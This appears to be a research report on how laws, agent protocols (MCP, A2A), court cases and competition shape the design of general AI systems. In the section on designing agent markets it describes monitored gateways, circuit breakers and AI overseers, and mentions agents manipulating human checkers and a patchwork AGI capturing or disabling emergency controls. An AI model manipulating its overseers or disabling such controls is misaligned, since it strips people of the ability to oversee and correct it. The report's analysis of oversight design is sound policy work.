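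In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the mathematics of federated learning to train language models on groups of machines with slow connections between them. With eight groups, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A technique that engineers developed partly to protect what people typed into a narrow system could therefore help to train general ones across several data centres. Developers would adopt it for reasons unrelated to privacy, and it would change how they organise training but leave the finished model much the same.

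### Compute thresholds for general models

The AI Act also regulates general models directly. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* by the law firm Freshfields. The model's developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can revise the threshold.

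A threshold like this gives developers a reason to stay just below it, but there is no good evidence that any have done so. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above the threshold by about the middle of 2025, and 22 more that might have been. It looked for models above the threshold, so its list cannot show whether an unusual number fall just below. Its estimates are also too rough to show this. Those that inferred computing power from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models fall between 1.0 and 1.2 times the threshold, where a developer trying to avoid the duties would least want to be, though several of those six appeared before the final law.

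OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods for reasoning, which could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals and lacked the time to apply these methods to a larger model. This explanation doesn't involve regulation, and it accounts for the reduction better than an attempt to avoid regulation does.

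The threshold can still unintentionally favour some designs. DeepSeek-V3's published training figures imply about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about ten times as many, although it has fewer parameters. V3 avoids the presumption largely because it is a mixture of experts. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the threshold should change over time. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general models, can also designate a model because of its capabilities.

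These rules suit a network of models badly. Ten specialists that each took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train would together use five times the threshold, but none would cross it. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, argues that the law should not favour one technical or organisational design without a clear reason, and that agents which work across changing tasks do not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk system and general-purpose model. If the duties became expensive enough, developers would have a legal reason to build a network of specialists. At present, the cost of training and connecting the models probably affects their choice much more.

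The rules also favour building on somebody else's model. A company that modifies a general model may take on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than most companies use to adapt a model. A bank that lightly adapts a large model therefore has fewer duties than one that trains its own, which slightly encourages companies to build many products on a few base models.

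California's SB 53, a law that mainly requires disclosure, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish certain information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated system architecture by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

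### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission gained powers over providers of general models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

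The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So far, regulators have asked for documents and explanations. These requests could lead to changes in testing or security, but they are too recent to have influenced a model that developers had already designed.

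Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may also apply to models a company keeps in-house. This matters for the proposal because a laboratory might use the first AGI internally for months before anyone else had access to it. If the law did not apply during that period, rules about release would come too late to influence the system.

Transparency rules have had a more concrete effect. Since August, providers have had to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice for this marking. One signatory, OpenAI, attaches signed records of origin to its output and also uses SynthID, an invisible watermark. Developers don't need a different network to add such marks,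 because they can do it in the software around a model or in the step that selects its next word.

### Rules about what models say

China's rules regulate training more closely than the European ones. The interim measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to use lawful training data. Technical requirements from 2024 set numerical thresholds for these rules. A developer should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which prevents developers from complying with a model that refuses everything.

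Jedlička cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions, as one would expect from these rules. The refusals are a measurable political effect on general models, but they can be easy to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer such questions, and reported that the model reasoned about as well as before. Gaps in the original training data might be harder to repair, because the model would lack the information needed to answer.

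The US government has used its purchasing power to influence AI design. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A supplier can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the weights. Since a company can change standing instructions quickly, it could sell a neutral version to the government and another version to everyone else.

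Both sets of rules are mainly a response to chatbots, though China already had rules for recommender systems. They are good evidence for the weak version but do little to show that narrow AI is the cause.

### How opposition organises, and what may override it

Public reactions to AI can lead to laws, and Jedlička describes how those reactions might develop. People first interpret what AI is doing to them. Whom the public blames for a layoff may matter more than whether AI caused it. Organisers then unite scattered complaints around a shared cause, and unions, parties or campaigns act on it. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The writers' contract stops studios from requiring them to use AI, so it regulates how AI may be used.

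Mobilisation can provoke counter-mobilisation. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. Reactance, people's tendency to try to restore a freedom they feel is under threat, could intensify the conflict.

Institutions then make the results differ between countries. The United States has deep financial markets and has relied largely on voluntary standards, the European Union has traditions of market regulation and social protection, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects AI to develop at different speeds and along different paths. The rules in the table differ in this way. But different rules lead to different designs only if developers build separate systems for each market, and developers can often adjust one model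 instead, using filters, instructions and further training.

Jedlička also proposes that a "social singularity" could come before any technical one, meaning a break in social life that people bring about because they expect AI to surpass them. This reaction could slow or stop AI, or fail to do either. He accepts that the outcome is hard to predict, which makes the idea hard to test. The idea also concerns fear of future general systems, whereas this report is about the effects of narrow ones. Anger over face recognition could add to the same reaction, but Jedlička's argument about expectations is not evidence that it has.

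Genewein and colleagues list "deliberate slowdown" among the frictions that might delay progress from AGI to superintelligence. A severe accident, misuse by criminals or armies, or a public backlash could lead governments to cap progress. They cite research in which the public supported regulation even when it would postpone benefits. But they expect economic pressure and international rivalry to work against a slowdown, and they expect companies to move work to countries with weaker rules.

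One version of the argument that a slowdown is hopeless resembles natural selection. States that adopt technologies which make them richer and stronger survive and expand, while states that refuse lose influence. This may describe centuries of history, but selection between states is slow, and AGI could arrive within a few years. Over that period, the pressure to keep up would have to come mostly from leaders' fear of falling behind. Unlike selection, that fear responds to persuasion and agreements, so a slowdown is less hopeless than the argument suggests.

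Some people in the industry also believe that no company can slow down alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown, outside evaluators, and a waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that the EU had written much of this into law a year earlier.

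A slowdown would affect design only if it slowed some approaches more than others. After a uniform two-year pause, every laboratory would have the same plans as before, plus two years of small experiments. A cap on the size of a single training run, by contrast, would block the simplest way to improve one model but still let developers connect many smaller ones, so it would favour the patchwork route. Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility of intervening on individual pathways, but no government has yet imposed such a cap.

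### The dispute over Europe's timetable

The EU's 2026 decision to delay parts of the AI Act is a test of whether competitive pressure overrides public concern. If it does, the law should have become weaker throughout, whereas effective opposition should have preserved or strengthened some protections.

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them by 16 months for most uses, to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recounts that supporters spoke of simplification and of protecting Europe's competitiveness. That fits Genewein and colleagues' prediction. But the delay was also due to missing standards, which would have caused trouble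 even if Europe had no rivals.

Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Lawmakers replaced the Commission's proposed flexible delay, which depended on when the standards were ready, with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission had also proposed making it easier to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers extended this permission to all AI systems and models but restored the stricter test of necessity.

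Enforcement against general models began on schedule. The delayed rules were mostly those for narrow systems, including the ones that would have required logs and human oversight. This is unfavourable for the proposal, because the delayed rules are the part of the law that came most directly from narrow AI's effects and that most affects system architecture. They will now take effect at least 16 months later than planned, and the first general systems may be in use by then.

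Lawmakers also added a ban, which took effect in December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. General image models can produce such pictures as well as specialised "nudification" apps can, so the ban affects how models are built as well as how they may be used. A developer might remove certain images from the training data, train the model to refuse, or add a filter that checks each picture before the user receives it.

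## How rules for connecting agents shape a network of AIs

If general ability first appears in a network of limited AI systems, as the patchwork AGI hypothesis holds, it will depend partly on which systems are allowed to exchange work. Similarly, a hospital that stopped its laboratory from sending results to the wards would treat fewer illnesses with the same staff. This is the most direct way for the social and political effects of narrow AI to shape general AI, because a new technical standard or a court ruling on access can change the architecture of the whole system without anyone redesigning a model.

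The link to narrow AI is weaker because most of the evidence concerns the effects of general systems. Engineers developed the main connection standards for agents built on general language models.

### What the two main protocols do

An agent protocol is a shared format for requests and replies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. The announcement of the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a sample request in which an application asks a server to search for otters. The request is a short text containing the protocol version, the application's name, the operation (calling a tool), the tool's name (search) and the search term. The server runs the search and returns the result for the model to use.

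This format makes it easier to control what agents do. The request's header contains the operation and the tool's name, so a bank's gateway could let agents search but block transfers without reading the rest of the message. A server can also reply that it needs more input, and the application then repeats the request with the user's answer. The database company Supabase plans to use this to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

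Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives the example of a four-step exchange in which a planning agent needs a driving route from another company's agent.

1. The planner fetches the other agent's card, a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills, how to reach it and how to log in.
2. The planner sends a message asking for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.
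3. The other agent opens a numbered task and reports whether it is in progress or waiting for more information.
4. The other agent returns the route and marks the task as completed. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

The planner never learns which model, tools or memory the other agent uses. That agent may itself use MCP to query a map service.

### Who governs the standards and who uses them

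The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts both protocols. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as its founders, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others. The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects. But each project keeps full control of its technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

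Two lead maintainers have the final say over MCP: David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol, and Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic. Under the Model Context Protocol's published governance rules, they can veto any decision and appoint or remove the core maintainers, who include engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, but two thirds of the core maintainers must approve any change. No company has a reserved seat, and governments have no formal role.

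The licence lets a rival that dislikes a decision copy the specification and change it. However, the rival would risk losing compatibility with everyone who kept the original, so the maintainers' influence grows with the number of users.

Both protocols are widely used, though most of the figures come from their supporters. MCP's main software kits are downloaded almost half a billion times a month, but automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly, so this doesn't measure the number of users. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP had reached 98 times their January level, but it doesn't give the January figure. The software-monitoring company Honeycomb gives a clearer figure, stating that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

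The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier. An organisation can support a standard without using it much, so examples of use are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard connection between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is adopting A2A so that people can start messages and calls through an assistant. Huawei chose A2A, which began at Google, even though it has been under US trade restrictions since 2019.

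IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025, as we would expect if a standard becomes more useful with each adopter. But message formats are still fairly easy to change, so lock-in to a particular one looks unlikely so far. Ghumare writes that almost all the details in guides from 2025 are now wrong. An agent can offer the old and new versions of A2A side by side, and MCP's maintainers promise to keep outdated features for at least twelve months. The broader arrangement, in which separate agents publish their skills and hide how they work, may be harder to change because companies are organising their products around it.

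### What a divided network loses

Suppose each of fifty services might need to work with any of the others. If every pair needs its own adapter, software that translates between the two, developers have to write 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 adapters. Under one shared standard, each service needs only one adapter, so developers have to write 50.

If law or commercial rivalry splits the services into five closed groups of ten, each group contains 45 pairs, so only 225 of the original 1,225 pairs, or about 18%, can still connect. The developers still have to write 50 adapters. The loss is greater for tasks that need more than two services, because all of them must be in the same group.

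| Services needed | Combinations in one network | Combinations in five closed groups | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 19,600 | 600 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 230,300 | 1,050 | 0.5% |

These figures probably overstate the practical harm, because most combinations are useless: a parking app, for example, rarely needs a Latin translator. If each group has its own search engine, document reader and translator, a customer in one group may lose only some choice and the benefit of price competition. The split matters more when one group holds something the others can't replace, such as a hospital's scans.

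The groups may not stay closed either. Ten gateways, one between each pair of groups, would let all 1,225 pairs of agents connect again. Whoever ran the gateways could inspect, charge for or refuse the 1,000 connections between groups.

The count also leaves out the falling cost of building adapters. AI can write many of them cheaply, and an agent that can use a website the way a person does may not need one. In that case, whether the agent has permission to use the site matters more than whether a standard exists.

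### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon won a court order blocking this in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. The decision depended on where each part of the system runs, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

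Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. As the court understood it, those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person, treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

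The ruling gives developers a legal reason to prefer one architecture over another. The law firm WSGR's client note *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections from their own systems to other companies' websites. A developer can follow this advice by running the browser on the user's machine and the model in a data centre. This is one of the clearest examples of law affecting how engineers design AI systems, although the note doesn't show how many of them have changed their designs.

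The judges also said a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service and try to block agents by technical means. WSGR notes that the ruling leaves open claims under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's property. The ruling also concerned a temporary order, and other US appeals courts could disagree. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

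Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported later in September that Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could affect the legal advantage of Comet's design, because the August ruling relied on the court's understanding of which computers contacted Amazon's.

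Amazon also helps run the standards that connect agents. David Nalley, a director at AWS, chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board. Amazon's cloud business can profit when customers' agents connect to many services, but its shop may lose advertising income if agents do the browsing. An open protocol gives both sides of a connection a common format, but it doesn't require either side to connect.

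Little of this began with narrow AI. The hacking law dates from the 1980s, and one precedent Amazon relied on was a dispute between Facebook and a company that combined people's social media accounts. The new element is an assistant that can use an unfamiliar website, an ability of general models.

### Identity, payment and liability

A shop can refuse agents only if it can recognise them, which is difficult when an agent works through an ordinary browser. Signed agent cards, which A2A introduced in 2026, let one system check cryptographically who issued another agent's card. If shops required something similar, they could hold an agent's owner responsible for fraud, but they could also exclude a competitor's agents.

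Companies can already restrict the agents their own staff use. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes an extension to MCP that puts this control in the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins. Two banks with different lists of approved suppliers would then have different networks, even if they used the same protocol and model.

Payment companies can also decide who takes part. A shopping agent and a merchant's agent can discuss products and prices through A2A, while the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles authorisation of the payment. The Linux Foundation reports that more than 60 payment and financial organisations supported AP2 by April 2026. A compatible standard for online shopping can use AP2 to record cryptographic evidence that the user agreed to a purchase. If banks refused to process agents' payments without this evidence,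 it would become a condition of doing business even where no law required it.

Liability rules may shape the network more than rules about identity or payment. Suppose a mistake in an automated financial report costs a client $1 million, and the owner of the agent that assembled the report must pay unless they can prove that another agent was at fault. The owner then has good reason to use only a few well-known suppliers, keep detailed records and require the suppliers to have insurance. If the law instead made it easy to recover the money from whichever supplier made the mistake, the owner could take more risks with unfamiliar suppliers.

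When many agents contribute to a harmful decision, it may be hard to tell which one caused the harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single body rather than its individual employees. Somebody would then have to define which agents belong to a group, and the owners of agents that meet briefly for one task might object to sharing responsibility for it. The Perplexity ruling does not resolve this problem either, because a user may count as the person who accessed a shop and still have a claim against the developer of an assistant that ordered ten televisions by mistake.

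### Designing a market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that people deliberately design the markets in which agents trade. A market with no connection to the outside world would be the safest, but its agents couldn't do much useful work. They therefore prefer a semi-open market, in which every connection to the outside goes through a monitored gateway and people approve important actions. They acknowledge that agents might produce too many requests for people to check properly, or might manipulate those people.

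Each agent in this market would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. A tamper-resistant log would record its transactions, and agents that broke the rules would lose access. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly. Before taking on high-risk work, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

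If an agent's owner can gain $500 by skipping a safety check, and the overseer catches one case in ten, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the bond is more than $5,000. A large company could pay this for thousands of agents, while a small developer might struggle to pay it for one. A bond this large could therefore make the market safer but reduce the number of companies in it.

Other parts of the plan would change the connections themselves. Agents that run code might have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach agents with access to data. Small taxes on exchanges could discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. The market could also charge agents for polluting shared information. In one example, an agent pays a high fee for adding text to a shared database if 95% of it repeats what is already there, because the repetition makes searching worse for everyone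 else.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can inspect and regulate the exchanges between its members. But rules that make exchanges slower or more expensive give developers a reason to avoid them. A company could escape the taxes and the waits at gateways by replacing its four reporting agents with one model. Regulators would need comparable rules for work inside a single model to avoid favouring that design.

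The plan also needs someone to run the registry, the logs and the emergency controls. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture these systems and disable or misuse them. Several independent overseers would reduce this risk but could make it harder to stop a fast-moving failure.

### AIs that check one another

Evans and colleagues are more interested in institutions than in prices. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Under what they call institutional alignment, AI systems would have similar roles, with rules about what each may do and which others it must check. They compare training one model through human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and consider it unsuitable for billions of agents.

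For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private systems would also check government ones. Evans and colleagues want people to remain part of these institutions.

This proposal starts from narrow AI more clearly than the agent protocols do, because hiring algorithms and risk scores are narrow systems with well-known political effects. If governments responded to those effects by building auditing systems, and later connected general systems to the auditing systems, the effects of narrow AI would have changed the architecture. So far, this is an idea in a short essay, and no one has tested it.

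Auditing by AIs also depends on legal powers that a protocol can't provide. An auditing AI needs access to a company's records, and somebody has to decide what happens when the company's AI disputes the result. A market also needs courts, since a seller could contest the loss of a bond. The two proposals are therefore compatible, but Tomašev and colleagues mainly try to make bad behaviour unprofitable, while Evans and colleagues mainly rely on particular systems to find it.

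Checking works best when the checker makes different mistakes from the AI it checks. If one AI misses 10% of discriminatory decisions and an independent auditor also misses 10%, together they miss only 1%. If the auditor is a copy of the first AI with different instructions, it might miss nearly the same 10%.

### SingularityNET in practice

SingularityNET is a working attempt at the kind of open market that Montes and Goertzel recommended. The project raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens in December 2017 and launched a test version of its market in early 2019. Developers list AI services in a public registry on the Ethereum blockchain but run them on ordinary computers. A buyer deposits tokens with an automated contract and attaches a signed promise of payment to each request. The developer can collect payment for many requests at once, rather than paying a blockchain fee for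 each one.

This system shows that strangers can list and pay for AI services without one company owning the market. It doesn't solve the harder problem of judging the results. A buyer who receives a bad financial report can limit the loss to the fee by stopping payment, unless they have already acted on the report.

There is little independent evidence of how much the market is used, and there appears to be no reliable outside count of its paying customers. The token sale showed demand from investors, who may have had no need for the services. Token prices are a poor measure of use because people can trade tokens without using any AI. Researchers could learn more from the deposits and payments recorded on the blockchain, though these records leave out free requests and combine many paid ones. In 2024 the project merged its token with those of two other blockchain AI projects, Fetch.ai and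 Ocean Protocol, and Ocean left the alliance the following year.

SingularityNET has not produced a leading AI system. The strongest systems still come from companies that train models in large data centres, so its record does not support the idea that an open market by itself leads to AGI. It is weaker evidence against open networks in general, because the market opened before language models could reliably read a description of an unfamiliar tool and use it correctly. MCP arrived once they could, and it let developers use their existing accounts and payment methods, whereas SingularityNET's customers had to obtain tokens.

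### The same models behind every service

Open connections may make little difference to the core of the network if a few companies supply nearly all the models. Suppose that 40 of the fifty services use one company's model, five use a second and five use a third. The diversity measure used for research topics gives

1 / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.5.

By this measure, the fifty services are only as diverse as one and a half equally popular models, though someone looking at the agent cards might count fifty independent agents. These shares are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because A2A hides which model each agent uses.

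This is a strong objection to the patchwork route. If the most popular model can perform most of the tasks, the general ability belongs mainly to that model, and the network supplies data, tools and customers. The model's owner could disable 40 services by withdrawing it, even if every connection stayed open. A flaw in the model could also affect all 40 at once. Tomašev and colleagues mention that using copies of one model has an advantage, because the copies may be less likely to work at cross-purposes.

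The objection weakens the middle version of the proposal less, because the connection rules still determine which data the copies can reach, what they can buy and when a person must approve their actions.

Open protocols can also weaken a model supplier's position. Other agents don't need to know which model a service uses, so its owner can switch to a competitor's model without asking them to change anything. This helps only if that model is good enough, and it doesn't encourage an unusual internal design.

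Models also influence the protocols. When MCP's maintainers removed the protocol's hidden record of a session, they recommended giving the model a visible reference number to pass from one tool to the next. They had found that this worked better because the model could read and use the number. The standard reflects what current language models do well, which could slightly disadvantage a future system that handles information differently.

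Agent cards already have a field for the name of the organisation that provides the agent. If they also had to name the underlying model, researchers could measure how concentrated the network is in a few models, and a company looking for an independent auditor could avoid hiring a copy of the system it wanted to check.

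## Pressures that lead different societies to the same design

If one company's model runs forty out of fifty AI services, it may simply work better than the others. Countries could adopt the same design for this reason too. A design that does more for the same money will attract buyers under any government, and rulers who dislike it may adopt it anyway because their rivals have. On this view, scandals, laws and export bans can delay AI or change its details, but every society that can afford advanced AI ends up with much the same kind.

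### How competition removes alternatives

Technological determinism has a poor reputation among historians. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Their critics studied particular inventions closely and found people making choices, often between competing designs. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, accepts those findings but thinks such studies miss patterns that appear only over long periods. In academic work published in 2015 and a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposed a mechanism that could produce these patterns even though people make all the decisions.

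Military and economic competition leads different societies to the same design. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second. Most leaders foresee this danger and adopt the technology before they are forced to.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gunmaking under central control and largely closed the country to foreigners. Dafoe's claim that Japan lost the technology is too strong, since many villages kept guns to protect their crops from animals. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years a revolution had replaced the shoguns with a government determined to learn Western industrial methods. Japan had resisted outside pressure for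 about two centuries, helped by the sea around it.

Another example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is closer to the middle version of the proposal because it concerns how machines are connected. Britain used to generate electricity in many small local systems, which arguably suited its political traditions but cost more than a national grid. Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926, so ordinary economic pressure probably did more to bring it about than the Second World War, to which Dafoe dates the change.

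In both cases a society gave up an arrangement that had become a serious disadvantage. Competition has less effect on differences that do little harm. Eastern Japan still uses alternating current at 50 hertz and western Japan at 60, because in the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators and Osaka bought American ones. More than a century of industrial competition hasn't removed this difference, even though the mismatch limited how much power the west could send east after the 2011 tsunami.

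Competition between states can also be slow. A country whose economy grows one percentage point a year faster than its neighbour's needs about 70 years to double its relative size. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

AI companies compete much faster than states do. A laboratory can learn within days that a rival's model scores higher, and it can use benchmarks to test its own designs before releasing them. But customers and armies choose a system for what it does, and they rarely know what kind of network it uses. Competition should therefore lead rival societies to similar abilities, but to similar designs only where one design is much better than the rest.

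Dafoe thinks such pressures often lead different societies to the same design, and that claims of path dependence are "probably overstated". Dafoe also doubts that people can easily steer technology, because they would have to identify two workable routes and predict where each leads. This is a good reason to be sceptical of plans to choose AGI's design in advance. It is a weaker objection to the idea that narrow AI's social and political effects shape that design, since a privacy scandal or an export ban can change a design without anyone foreseeing the result.

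### Capabilities and methods

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a broader claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless science and technology effectively stop. If funders neglect one route to a capability, researchers may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. Bostrom says the conjecture could fail if a technology is physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if a capability depends on a single technology that nobody ever develops.

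The conjecture is about what people will be able to do in the long run. Bostrom allows that the order and timing of developments could differ, and even that history could have produced quite different technological systems at some points. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the strong version of the proposal. Two histories could both produce machines that prove theorems and run hospitals, even if the first such machines used different networks. The conjecture counts more against permanent lock-in, because it implies that somebody would eventually build a neglected design if it offered a capability no other design could, though perhaps long after the first AGI.

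The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first but later holds it back. General methods that keep improving with more computation eventually win, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Search and learning seem to be the two methods that scale this way. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers. Sutton also cites DARPA's speech recognition contests, dating them to the 1970s, though Koch and Peterson's history puts the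 decisive ones in 1987 and 1988.

The bitter lesson is a strong argument that any society with enough computing power will prefer machine learning to hand-written rules, but it doesn't establish which learning system will win. "The Bitter Lesson" calls for agents that can discover things for themselves rather than contain what people have already discovered, and in 2025 Sutton argued that language models were a dead end for much the same reason. The bitter lesson also depends on researchers having access to cheaper computation. If export controls cut a laboratory off from better chips, it might find hand-built shortcuts worthwhile for longer.

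### Image networks with the same computing budget

Two successful designs for image recognition can be compared fairly directly. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring points belong together. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as an older kind of convolutional network to reach the same performance, and transformers then largely took over the field.

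Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, suspected that researchers had been comparing new transformers with outdated convolutional networks. They trained networks of increasing size from a newer convolutional family, NFNet, on about four billion labelled images, without changing the design. Performance improved steadily with computing power, as it does for language models. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet and compared their best results with published results for transformers.

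| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours on newer TPU-v4 chips | Core-hours on older TPU-v3 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 (estimate) |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 (estimate) | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 (estimate) | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 (estimate) | Over 500,000 |

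NFNet, a convolutional network, took slightly fewer core-hours to train than any of the transformers on the newer chip, for which engineers had optimised it. On the older chip, the TPU-v3, two of the transformers needed fewer core-hours than NFNet would have. (The paper gives NFNet's TPU-v3 figure as 250 core-hours, evidently a misprint for 250,000.) The best choice therefore depended partly on the hardware, which is consistent with Hooker's hardware lottery.

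Other comparisons also find small differences. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that modernised convolutional networks matched or outperformed transformers of similar size. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined the two designs and almost matched an earlier NFNet while using half the training time and half the parameters. Good engineering can evidently save a factor of two, but it is not exclusive to either family.

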